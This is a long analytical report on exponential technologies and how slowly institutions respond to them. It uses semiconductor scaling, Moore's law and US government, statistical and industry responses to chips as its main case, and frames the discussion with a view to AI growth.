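# Earlier exponential technologies, how institutions responded to them, and whether AI follows the same path

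## What the claim about exponential technologies says

An exponential technology is one that improves, or falls in price, by roughly the same percentage every year for a long period. The computer chip is the standard example, because the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Such growth looks modest for years and then brings very large changes in a short time. People often argue that governments, courts and firms handle it badly, noticing the trend late and then having to change fast. Many of them add that the same will happen with artificial intelligence (AI).

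Recent versions of the claim emphasise different things. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that AI is "advancing exponentially", that people tend to expect linear change, and that policymakers therefore risk underestimating what is coming. They support the point about expectations with a remark by the physicist Albert Bartlett, not a record of any institution's forecasts. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, emphasise that law is very slow and that information may reach governments months or years after frontier researchers have it. *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, in HKS Student Policy Review, is more hopeful. It says that industrialisation and the internet each looked limitless until growth slowed, and that people coped by inventing new frameworks such as standard time, the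 metric system and national income accounts. None of these works measures how long an institution took to recognise a trend or act on it, and the claim needs some definitions before anyone can test it.

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. If it starts at x and takes a time T to double, called its doubling time, then after a time t it equals x · 2^(t/T).

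A machine that performs 100 units of work and improves by 41% a year reaches 141 after one year and about 200 after two, so its doubling time is two years. Doubling at that pace, it performs 3,200 units after ten years and 102,400 after twenty, and half of that final figure comes from the last two years. On an ordinary chart, the first decade looks almost flat. A logarithmic scale removes this effect by giving equal ratios equal height, so the step from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the step from 51,200 to 102,400. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the doubling time, and any change of pace appears as a bend.

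No physical quantity grows exponentially forever. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. At 1% of the limit, the quantity still grows at 99% of its full rate. The table compares an exponential with a logistic curve that has the same starting point, the same underlying growth rate and a limit of 1,000.

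| Doubling periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the two curves differ by 3%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After seven they differ by 11%, which is still hard to see on a logarithmic chart covering several powers of ten. Early readings also do not show how high the limit is. If the limit were one million instead of one thousand, the fifth reading would be 32.0 rather than 31.0.

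A straight line in early data is therefore compatible with both shapes, so evidence about the limit has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, cost or the supply of inputs. HKS Student Policy Review, for example, predicts that shortages of power, chips and data will slow the trend in AI, but it gives no date. The S-curve in the table rises more than a hundredfold before its bend becomes obvious, so knowing that growth must eventually stop does not much help an official decide whether to act this year.

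### Measuring a delay

An institution can be "late" in two ways. Recognition lag is the time from when published data show a trend to when an institution builds it into its own forecasts or rules. Response lag is the time from that recognition to the institution's first binding or funded action. Suppose published data show a trend in 2000, an agency includes it in its forecasts in 2006, and the agency first funds a response in 2008. The recognition lag is six years and the response lag is two. If the lags were reversed, the total delay would still be eight years, but better forecasting would have done little to shorten it because most of the delay came after recognition.

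Dividing an institution's lag by the technology's doubling time shows how many times the technology doubled while the institution waited, which the number of years alone does not show. With a doubling time of two years, a three-year lag is 1.5 doublings, and the technology ends the lag at about 2.8 times its starting level. With a doubling time of four months, the same lag is 9 doublings, a factor of 512. Both O'Neill and colleagues and Nagar and Eaves use a doubling time of seven months for the tasks that AI can complete, which makes a three-year lag about 5.1 doublings, a factor of about 35.

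The institution behaves the same way in each of these examples, so a growing lag in doublings may reflect faster technology rather than a decline in the institution. The lag also measures only how far behind the institution is, not the resulting harm, which may be very small if nobody depends on the quantity that rose 512-fold.

### Older explanations of slow institutions

Scholars were writing about institutional delay long before AI. In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag". He separated material culture, meaning tools, machines and buildings, from the laws, customs and beliefs people use to adjust to it. He argued that in modern times most change starts in material culture and the adjustment follows later. His theory already included exponential growth because, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, inventions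 combine with earlier inventions, so the number of possible new ones rises with the stock. Ogburn gave six reasons for the delay and ranked none of them first. Sometimes nobody has yet devised the institution that the new conditions require. The legislative calendar could also cause delay, since most American state legislatures met only every two years. Often one group suffers from the old arrangement, but society as a whole has to agree to the new one and its wealthier members have to pay for it. Germany had a compensation scheme for injured workers in 1884, and Ogburn concluded that a lack of knowledge did not explain why American states took so long to follow, which makes their delay mostly what this report calls response lag.

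Ogburn's opening example, American forestry, shows how hard such delays are to date. Settlers with more trees than they needed cleared them freely, and the habit continued after trees were no longer abundant. Ogburn dated the start of a serious conservation movement to no earlier than 1904 and judged that it should have begun around 1875, which gave a lag of at least 25 years. He based the later date on events, but the earlier one on his opinion of when people ought to have acted. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the concept stayed popular despite criticism, reports that critics attacked it for this subjectivity. Measuring the lag from the publication of data avoids part of this problem. Recognition came "rather suddenly", in Ogburn's words, but in 1922 many private owners were still cutting in the old way and reforestation remained largely a theory, so the forestry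 case also fits the common claim less well than it first seems to.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is visible, the economy has grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. The dilemma does not depend on exponential growth, and even a perfectly alert institution would face it, because the knowledge it needs does not yet exist. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), his remedies for it include keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies that people can still correct after a mistake,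 such as systems of many small units rather than a few very large ones.

The dilemma is weaker than it sounds. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often brings familiar hazards. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry regulators know. Control of car pollution did catch up, though only after millions of polluting cars had reached the road. Tighter rules also helped cut estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article concedes that such a record counts as success only where the damage done in the meantime is reversible. It also lists conditions that keep control difficult, such as capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined.

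Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected the main statements of it. In his own chapter, Marchant contrasts examples of exponential growth in fields such as computing and DNA sequencing with two faults in the law: lawmakers write rules for a static world, and legislatures, agencies and courts have all become slower in recent decades. As an example of a static rule, he cites an air pollution statute in which the United States Congress tied compliance requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. He lists procedural remedies: faster rule-making, mandatory reviews, and sunset clauses, under which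 a law expires unless legislators renew it.

In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland considers the opposite policy, in which lawmakers wait until a technology nears the market. He grants that this would spare researchers some premature rules, but objects that lawmakers would then have to learn everything at once, perhaps after the design had become too entrenched to change.

Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, as Askland's worry about entrenchment shows, but they lead to different advice. A legislature that could pass a statute in a week would solve much of Marchant's problem but very little of Collingridge's, because it still would not know what to put in it.

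### The claim in four parts

These accounts give good reasons to expect institutions to respond late. They give much less reason to expect rapid change afterwards, and Collingridge's argument is a reason to doubt it. The common claim combines four statements, and a reader can accept some and reject others: the technology improves at a steady rate; institutions recognise this late; once they do, they change fast; and AI follows the same course.

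A bend in the line on a logarithmic chart would be evidence against a steady rate, as would a doubling time that changes with the starting year an analyst picks. Anyone who claims a steady rate also has to say which quantity is growing steadily and why it matters to an institution. For AI, O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months, while the difficulty of the tasks that models complete doubled every seven months. They caution that the trend in task difficulty may not carry over to real-world work.

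The evidence for late recognition is in institutions' documents. A forecast, budget or rule that assumed the trend within about one doubling of the first published data would count against the claim. So would a forecast that predicted more growth than occurred, because the claim describes a different mistake. The choice of cases can decide the answer in advance, because someone who collects only famous surprises will find late recognition in all of them.

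Whether an institution changed fast is probably most fairly judged against the time it normally takes over a decision of similar weight. The claim that institutions changed fast is false if they accepted a trend and then took as long as usual to change, or if they changed the rules but practice stayed the same, as happened for years in American forestry. People who make the claim often treat "had to change fast" as if it meant "changed fast", but pressure to change doesn't show that institutions did.

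AI could depart from the earlier pattern through irregular progress, early recognition, or a slow response. The old cases could also be too reassuring. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no previous technology could speed up its own development without human help, as AI might. If that happened, AI's doubling time would shrink before institutions responded, and lags measured on chips would understate how far AI had advanced by the time they did. Nagar and Eaves expect countries' institutions to diverge, and to diverge more the faster AI capabilities grow and the more concentrated they become. If so, AI may follow no single course, with some countries responding early and others late.

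The next sections examine what kept the chip's growth steady and when governments, statisticians and firms responded. Later sections cover errors in projection and cases that the usual argument leaves out, with further tests from solar power, numerical limits in law and the slow spread of new technology through the economy. The last sections apply the same measurements to AI as of late 2026.

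## Finding what drives the growth: semiconductor scaling

A trend lasts only as long as its causes, so anyone who expects a technology to keep improving at a steady rate needs to know what drives the improvement. Computer chips are a good case to study because the engineers who forecast their growth also published their reasons.

### Moore's argument about cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of transistors, the electronic switches from which engineers build computers. Most electronics firms still wired separate transistors together by hand. In 1961 Fairchild had announced the first silicon integrated circuit, a chip whose components, including four transistors, were made together on one piece of silicon. Such chips cost far more than hand-wired circuits, and their only real customers were NASA and the American military, according to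 IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Moore had a commercial reason to predict that this would change. According to *Moore's Law@50*, by the museum curator David Laws (2015), Moore first wrote his forecast as an internal Fairchild paper meant to persuade customers to adopt the newest chips.

Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that, at any given time, there is a number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost of each component. Adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. Past a certain number, the cost per component rises again, because a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

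In a simplified model, that number depends on the density of defects and the size of the components. Suppose that making one circuit costs a fixed amount C and that a circuit with n components works with probability e^(−n/N), where N is larger when manufacturing is cleaner. The cost per working component is then C · e^(n/N) / n, which is lowest when n equals N. If N is 50, a circuit with 25 components costs 21% more per working component than the cheapest design, and one with 100 costs 36% more. Halving the density of defects doubles N to 100 and halves the lowest cost. Halving the area of each component has the same effect, because each component then has half the area in which a defect can occur.

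Only 10 to 20% of individual transistors worked, but IEEE Spectrum reports that a chip with eight transistors worked about as often as one transistor made alone. Defects cover an area, so a single one often ruined several neighbouring transistors at once. Many people had doubted that integration could be profitable, because a chip that needed all eight transistors would almost never work if they failed independently.

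In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. His figures only roughly fit the 1965 version of Moore's law, a doubling every year. Starting from 50, annual doubling gives 1,600 components in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975. IEEE Spectrum starts instead from a chip with roughly 64 components that Fairchild was about to release, which gives 65,536 after ten doublings.

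Moore had little evidence. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964, which he extended to a thousandfold increase in components. He did check whether the result was physically possible. At the precision manufacturers already had, 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch, and he thought higher yields would take only engineering work. By 1975 Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of his prediction.

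### The revision of 1975

Ten years after the first forecast, Moore divided the growth since 1959 into its sources and considered how much further each could go (*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, 1975). The table converts his factors into doublings.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 | No change in the trend |
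| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 | No change in the trend |
| Better use of the space on the chip | about 100 | 6.6 | At most another factor of four |

Moore called the last source "circuit and device cleverness". Wiring and the gaps that isolated components had taken up much of the surface of early chips, and designers had steadily put that space to use. The memory chip that Intel was preparing, a charge-coupled device, had almost no wasted space left. The other two sources alone would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore suggested that the pace might slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

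Part of Moore's reasoning failed, because charge-coupled memory proved too prone to errors and Intel abandoned it. The growth rate he predicted held up better. IEEE Spectrum reports that the number of components on logic chips, such as microprocessors, has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, and the number on memory chips about every 18 months.

Moore forecast the bend before it appeared in the data, which nobody could have done by extending the line on the chart. He also knew what his own company was about to release, which few outsiders did. His chart looked smoother than the industry's output had been. It has no points for 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only circuits near the practical limit of complexity and, as he later explained, could find none on sale in those years. Moore's law described the most complex chips that manufacturers could make economically, and the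 typical chip did not always follow the same trend.

### Dennard scaling and how it failed

Finer lines mattered more than Moore's table suggests, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. In the type of transistor they studied, the voltage on a part called the gate controls whether current flows through a channel beneath it. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate begins to lose control of the current. To avoid this, Dennard and colleagues divided the voltages and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by the same factor κ. They also multiplied the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by κ.

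Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor keeps its strength and the device works as before. The other quantities follow from these changes. The last column uses 1.4, which the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives as typical for one generation of chips.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage (V) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
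| Current (I) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance, the charge stored per volt (C) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay (V × C / I) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit (V × I) | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Area per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation could therefore hold twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with κ = 5 by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measurements nearly matched, though they attributed the closeness of the match partly to luck. Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely. The National Research Council notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that power per unit of area kept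 rising even after voltages began to fall.

The 1974 paper also identified the weakness that later ended this kind of scaling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. This leakage falls by a fixed ratio for each set drop in voltage below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, and the size of that drop depends on temperature rather than on the transistor's dimensions. If the current falls tenfold for every 0.1 volts, a threshold of 0.5 volts leaves a hundred-thousandth of the current flowing in the off state, while a threshold of 0.2 volts leaves a hundredth. Dennard and colleagues worried about this mainly for memory circuits. By the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, leakage affected chips generally, and engineers had to stop cutting voltages steeply. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (Shape of Code,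 2026) puts the practical minimum at about one volt.

In the National Research Council's formula, power per unit of area is proportional to the number of transistors in that area, the capacitance of each, the clock rate (how many times a second they can switch) and the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rule, the changes cancel: κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1. If the voltage stays fixed, the result is κ², so the heat per unit of area doubles with each generation. If the clock rate stays fixed too, the result is κ, or 40% more heat. Designers therefore stopped raising clock rates and began to slow down or switch off parts of a chip to keep it from overheating.

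Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. More cores help only with work that a programmer can divide. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's running time consists of steps that must run one after another, 64 cores can speed it up by a factor of at most 8.8. If those steps take a hundredth of the time, the limit is 39.

Another response was to design chips for one kind of work. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions, predicting which will come next and moving data, and a specialised chip can avoid most of this. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, has 65,536 small multipliers that work in step on the arithmetic of neural networks. Google aimed to make that work ten times faster and more energy-efficient. But a company can gain from removing general-purpose circuitry only once,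 so later gains have to come from better designs or better manufacturing.

### Which measure of the trend has ended

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times, and whether they are right depends on what they measure. The oldest measure is the number of components on a chip. Laws gives nearly 5 million transistors for an Intel Pentium in 1995 and more than a billion for the largest AMD and Intel processors in 2010, a doubling about every two years. However, a comparison of Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 forecast shows growth slowing from about 2000 and a roughly fifteenfold shortfall by 2018, equal to almost four doublings, or eight years at the forecast rate. Shape of Code dates the slowdown in shrinkage to about 2014 and adds that the names of chip generations, which once referred to a physical dimension, are now marketing. Density was thus still rising in early 2026,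 but more slowly than Moore forecast.

Clock speed is the clearest example of a trend that ended. Shape of Code describes it as flat since 2007. Measured by clock speed, exponential progress in computing stopped within a few years, while the number of transistors kept growing.

Cost per transistor is closest to Moore's original argument. According to IEEE Spectrum, it fell over fifty years from 30 dollars, in 2015 money, to about a billionth of a dollar, halving roughly every 17 months. For most of that time, manufacturers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon nearly constant while packing more transistors into it. They raised yields from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80 and 90%, and they moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips. The machines that print circuit patterns became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, an increase of about 14% a year,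 but also 100 times as fast.

In the decade before 2015, this balance began to slip. Finer patterns raised the cost of finished silicon by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year, so each transistor still became about 17% cheaper annually (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). At the same rate of cost increase, that saving would disappear if shrinkage slowed to about 9% a year. A new printing method using extreme ultraviolet light was expected as early as 2004 but still wasn't ready in 2015. The stopgap was to print the finest layers in two passes, which took twice as long. IEEE Spectrum suggested that 2015 might be the year transistors stopped getting cheaper. These figures don't show whether transistors are still getting cheaper in 2026, but shrinkage has slowed since 2015, which leaves less room to offset rising silicon costs.

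For most buyers the useful measure is the cost of a computation. If chip prices hold steady, processor speed on standard programs is a rough guide to that cost. Speed rose by about 52% a year from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, then by 23%, then 12%, and by the late 2010s only about 3%, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. For work that suits specialised chips, such as the arithmetic of neural networks, the cost of a computation kept falling much faster. In 2018, two competent engineers could have given an official opposite answers about whether computing was still improving exponentially, depending on the programs they ran.

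### How the industry organised the trend

No company could shrink transistors alone. A chip maker that planned to print finer lines needed new lenses, light-sensitive coatings, pattern masks and inspection tools from different suppliers at about the same time. If one supplier finished late, it held up everyone else, and those that had finished early had nobody to sell to. In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, began drawing up a national technology roadmap, with editions in 1994 and 1997. An international roadmap replaced it at the end of the decade and ran until 2016.

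The roadmaps set target dimensions for future years and specified what each kind of equipment and material would have to achieve to reach them. They also marked targets that no known manufacturing method could meet, which showed researchers where work was needed. Suppliers could then invest years ahead with some confidence that there would be customers and complementary tools for their products. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, traces both roadmaps to Moore and his closest associates. Intel's progress depended on other companies' materials and machines, so Moore promoted the law widely and used the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation across the industry.

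Competition had enforced a similar pace before any roadmap existed, because moving too slowly or attempting too large a step at once was costly. In the late 1970s American firms tried to build their next memory chip, the 64K, with techniques meant for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms, helped by joint research that their government co-financed, upgraded their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. Because the cost of making memory chips fell quickly as output grew, latecomers faced higher costs just as prices were dropping. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

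Historians and engineers disagree about how much of the growth this behaviour explains. The Computer History Museum, IEEE Spectrum and Laws call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expected their rivals to keep the pace and so invested enough to keep it themselves. Laws quotes Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, describing the law in 2002 as "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes Moore using the law more deliberately, to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors. A third view is that the growth came from the physics of silicon and the economics of yield, and that the law only described it.

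The dates help to distinguish these readings. Components per chip grew fastest between 1959 and 1975, when they doubled every year. Moore later recalled that he did not think anybody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975. He had used it to sell chips, but that is much less than setting the pace of the industry. A shared expectation is unlikely to have caused growth that came before it. It also could not overcome physical limits later. The companies that kept shrinking transistors after 2007 also wanted faster clock speeds but did not get them.

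Expectation and management probably explain the trend's steadiness better than its existence. The properties of silicon made a long series of improvements possible, but physics did not require them to arrive at regular two-year intervals. Changes in how the trend was defined also made it look steadier. IEEE Spectrum distinguishes an early period, in which progress meant putting more components on a chip, from a later one, in which it meant making transistors smaller and cheaper, even if the number on a chip did not rise. Other writers have applied the name "Moore's law" to processor speed. Because people can apply the law to a new measure when an old one stops improving, its long survival is weaker evidence of steady growth than the record of any single measure.

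### The rising research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. If the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth as before. Over forty years, that is a fall of about 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

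"Output" here means percentage growth, and counting the components added instead reverses the result. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the number of components by about a million. The last of those twenty doublings therefore added about half a million times as many components as the first, or some 29,000 times as many per researcher. Individual researchers had not become less able, but each further percentage point of improvement had become harder to achieve. The claim about exponential growth concerns these percentage gains.

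A rough calculation shows how much the steady growth depended on adding researchers. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers and falls as the technology advances, in proportion to A^(−β), where A is the level already reached. If an 18-fold rise in the number of researchers kept growth steady through a millionfold advance, β is about 0.21. With the number of researchers fixed at its starting level, chips in this model would have improved a little under 700-fold in forty years instead of a millionfold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to almost eight by the end.

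## Dating the response: governments, statisticians and firms facing the chip

Moore published his forecast on 19 April 1965, in an article showing that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Few officials are likely to have read it. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, notes that the article filled less than four pages of a trade magazine, between one on consumer electronics and one on space technology. The publication date is still a reasonable point from which to measure institutions' delay, because the article made the trend public.

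The dates of recognition and response matter, but so do the reasons officials gave at the time, which show whether they were reacting to the trend.

| Action | Year | Years after 1965 | Doublings after 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and the US Air Force choose integrated circuits | 1962 | −3 | −3 |
| A US federal committee reports on computer records | 1973 | 8 | 8 |
| US Congress passes the Privacy Act | 1974 | 9 | 9 |
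| Japan starts its VLSI research project | 1976 | 11 | 10.5 |
| US military starts its own advanced chip programme | 1979 | 14 | 12 |
| US Congress protects chip layouts from copying | 1984 | 19 | 14.5 |
| Intel leaves memory chips | 1985 | 20 | 15 |
| US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality | 1985 | 20 | 15 |
| The United States and Japan agree on chip trade | 1986 | 21 | 15.5 |
| US chip makers form SEMATECH, a research consortium | 1987 | 22 | 16 |
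| US statisticians adjust chip prices for quality | 1996 | 31 | 20.5 |
| Compaq buys Digital Equipment | 1998 | 33 | 21.5 |
| US Congress passes the CHIPS Act | 2022 | 57 | about 30 |
| US government takes a stake in Intel | 2025 | 60 | about 30 |

The last column counts doublings at a rate of one a year until 1975 and one every two years after that. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) also gives this revised rate. The figures for 2022 and 2025 allow for the slower growth since about 2000. Schaller puts the revised interval at 18 months, which would raise SEMATECH's lag from 16 doublings to 18.

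During those 16 doublings, the number of components on the densest chips rose about 65,000-fold. The founders of SEMATECH were slow only if they were trying to respond to this growth, and judging by the records, most institutions in the table seem to have been responding to something else.

### The government as first customer

In 1960 IBM was the largest private customer of every major American semiconductor firm, but it decided against using integrated circuits in its new 360 series of computers. Two public bodies took the risk instead, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a history of the American government's role in the industry. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile.

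Federal buyers took all $4 million of American integrated circuits shipped in 1962, 72% of the $79 million shipped in 1965 and 37% of the $312 million shipped in 1968. Federal purchases here include chips made for the Department of Defense, NASA and three other agencies, and the 1962 figures are estimates. Federal purchases rose to $115 million in 1968, but their share fell because commercial demand grew faster. The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that the Apollo computer alone used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each.

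These buyers wanted light, reliable equipment. A 1952 study had found that 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of its vacuum tubes, and large systems of separate transistors often failed at the connections. NASA and the Air Force could justify the new chips on those grounds without forecasting how fast chips would improve. Their orders were also large enough for manufacturers to learn how to make chips more cheaply. The lag in the table is negative because these purchases came before Moore described the trend, which they helped create.

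The government was worse at predicting which technology would win. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on a scheme for small circuit modules, and the Air Force backed a vague idea called molecular electronics. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit in 1958 without public money, although he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit at Fairchild, gave the military more credit for influencing research. He wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government spending grew into research worth about $100 million, much of it paid for by companies. Noyce was selling chips to the military, so he had a reason to praise its judgement.

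By 1979 the American military could no longer count on getting the best chips, because commercial customers bought far more and military orders came with awkward conditions, such as supplying the same chip for a weapon's whole lifetime. The military had been three years early with the technology in 1962, but now it was paying to catch up. The Department of Defense started a programme for very high speed integrated circuits, and the programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988. Intel refused to take part, partly because security rules might have restricted its commercial sales, and developed a chip with more than a million transistors on its own.

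### Computer records and the Privacy Act

Some members of Congress worried early about what computers would do to privacy. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) describes hearings in 1965 and 1966 on plans for a National Data Bank. One of these, "The Computer and Invasion of Privacy", took place in July 1966, 15 months after Moore's article. The hearings concerned the merging of personal records, a consequence of cheaper computing, and not the doubling of components.

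Legislation took much longer. Congress regulated private credit bureaus in 1970, but a bill to give people access to federal records about them got no further than hearings in 1972. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* recommended a federal "code of fair information practices" in July 1973, and the Privacy Act became law at the end of 1974. The recognition lag was little more than a year, and the response lag was more than eight. A better forecast of computing power in 1966 would probably not have led Congress to pass the law sooner.

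When the House committee finally recommended its bill, it cited both the growing exchange of data between agencies' computers and "recent disclosures of serious abuses", including illegal wiretapping and the misuse of tax records. Less than two months earlier, the Watergate scandal had forced President Nixon to resign. In 1973 his administration had issued an order letting the Agriculture Department inspect the tax returns of about 3 million people with farms, but withdrew it after public protest.

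The House bill let people inspect and correct federal records about themselves, and required agencies to get written consent before passing on personal data for non-routine purposes. These rights did not depend on computing power, so faster chips did not make them obsolete. However, the bill covered only federal agencies, which left out most of the organisations that bought computers as prices fell.

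### Computer prices in official statistics

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, is the clearest case of late recognition. Until December 1985, it held its price index for computers at 100 (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000, *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*). In effect, it assumed that computer prices never changed.

The economist Gregory Chow had published evidence to the contrary in 1967, estimating that the price of a mainframe computer of given quality fell by 21% a year between 1960 and 1965. Measured from his study, BEA's recognition lag was 18 years. Components per chip doubled about 13 times in that period, but the size of BEA's error depends on computer prices. At 21% a year, prices would have halved about six times, and equipment that cost $100 in 1967 would have cost about $1.40 in 1985. Two later estimates of the annual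 fall, for 1972 to 1984, were 14% and 19%. Even at 14%, the same equipment would have cost less than $7 by 1985.

Price statisticians usually compare the price of the same item from one month to the next. This works poorly when manufacturers keep replacing old models with faster ones. A quality-adjusted index deals with this by estimating what buyers pay for each improvement.

Suppose a computer costs $1,000 in both years but is twice as fast in the second. An index of the price per machine shows no change. A statistician compares many models on sale in the same year and finds that doubling the speed adds 60% to the price. In the second year, a machine with the old speed would therefore cost $1,000 / 1.6 = $625, and an index adjusted for speed in this way falls from 100 to 62.5. If businesses spend $10 million on computers in each year, their investment, measured in the first year's prices,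 rises from $10 million to $16 million. An index of price per unit of speed would fall further, to 50, as if buyers valued one fast machine as much as two slow ones.

The same adjustment applies when prices rise. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)*, the price of a product goes from $1.25 to $2.00, but 50 cents of the increase pays for better quality, so the adjusted increase is 20% instead of 60%.

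BEA developed its first quality-adjusted price index with IBM, covering processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) describes how the agency gradually extended it. BEA added personal computers in 1987, but until 1991 its figures showed flat prices for the years before 1969. It began adjusting chip prices for quality only in January 1996.

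The correction also caused an error in the opposite direction. BEA combined the growth of different products using prices from a fixed base year. Computers had been much more expensive then, so their rapid growth counted too heavily in the total. When BEA switched to weights that changed each year, its estimate of annual economic growth between 1991 and 1995 fell by half a percentage point. Falling computer prices accounted for about three-fifths of that change.

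BEA had missed almost all of the change in computer prices, but the mistake had a modest effect on figures for the whole economy because computers were a small part of what Americans produced. Landefeld and Grimm estimate that adjusting for the quality of personal computers added at most a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1995 and 1999.

### Competition with Japan

IBM's success in the early 1970s had badly damaged Japan's computer manufacturers. In response, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the VLSI project, named after very large-scale integration, the next stage of chip density. It ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost $288 million. Khan reports that the participating companies remained suspicious of one another and that Japanese makers of manufacturing equipment benefited most. Japan's dependence on foreign equipment fell from 75% in 1977 to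 50% in 1980. The project's planners wanted to beat a competitor, but they also had to assume that chips would keep getting denser, so the project was closer to a response to the trend itself than most cases in the table.

Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the market for the main type of computer memory chip fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's rose to about 75%. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, thinks that people sympathetic to the American industry greatly exaggerated the role of Japan's industrial policy. He gives more weight to Japanese firms' easier access to capital and American firms' quality problems. Khan also gives the VLSI project only a limited role, and credits the manufacturers' large investments and conservative designs as well.

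American chip makers formed a trade association in 1977, largely to seek help from Washington. One early result was the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which protected a chip's layout from copying for ten years. At the pace of Moore's law, the densest chips would hold 32 times as many components by the end of that term, so few layouts would still be worth copying.

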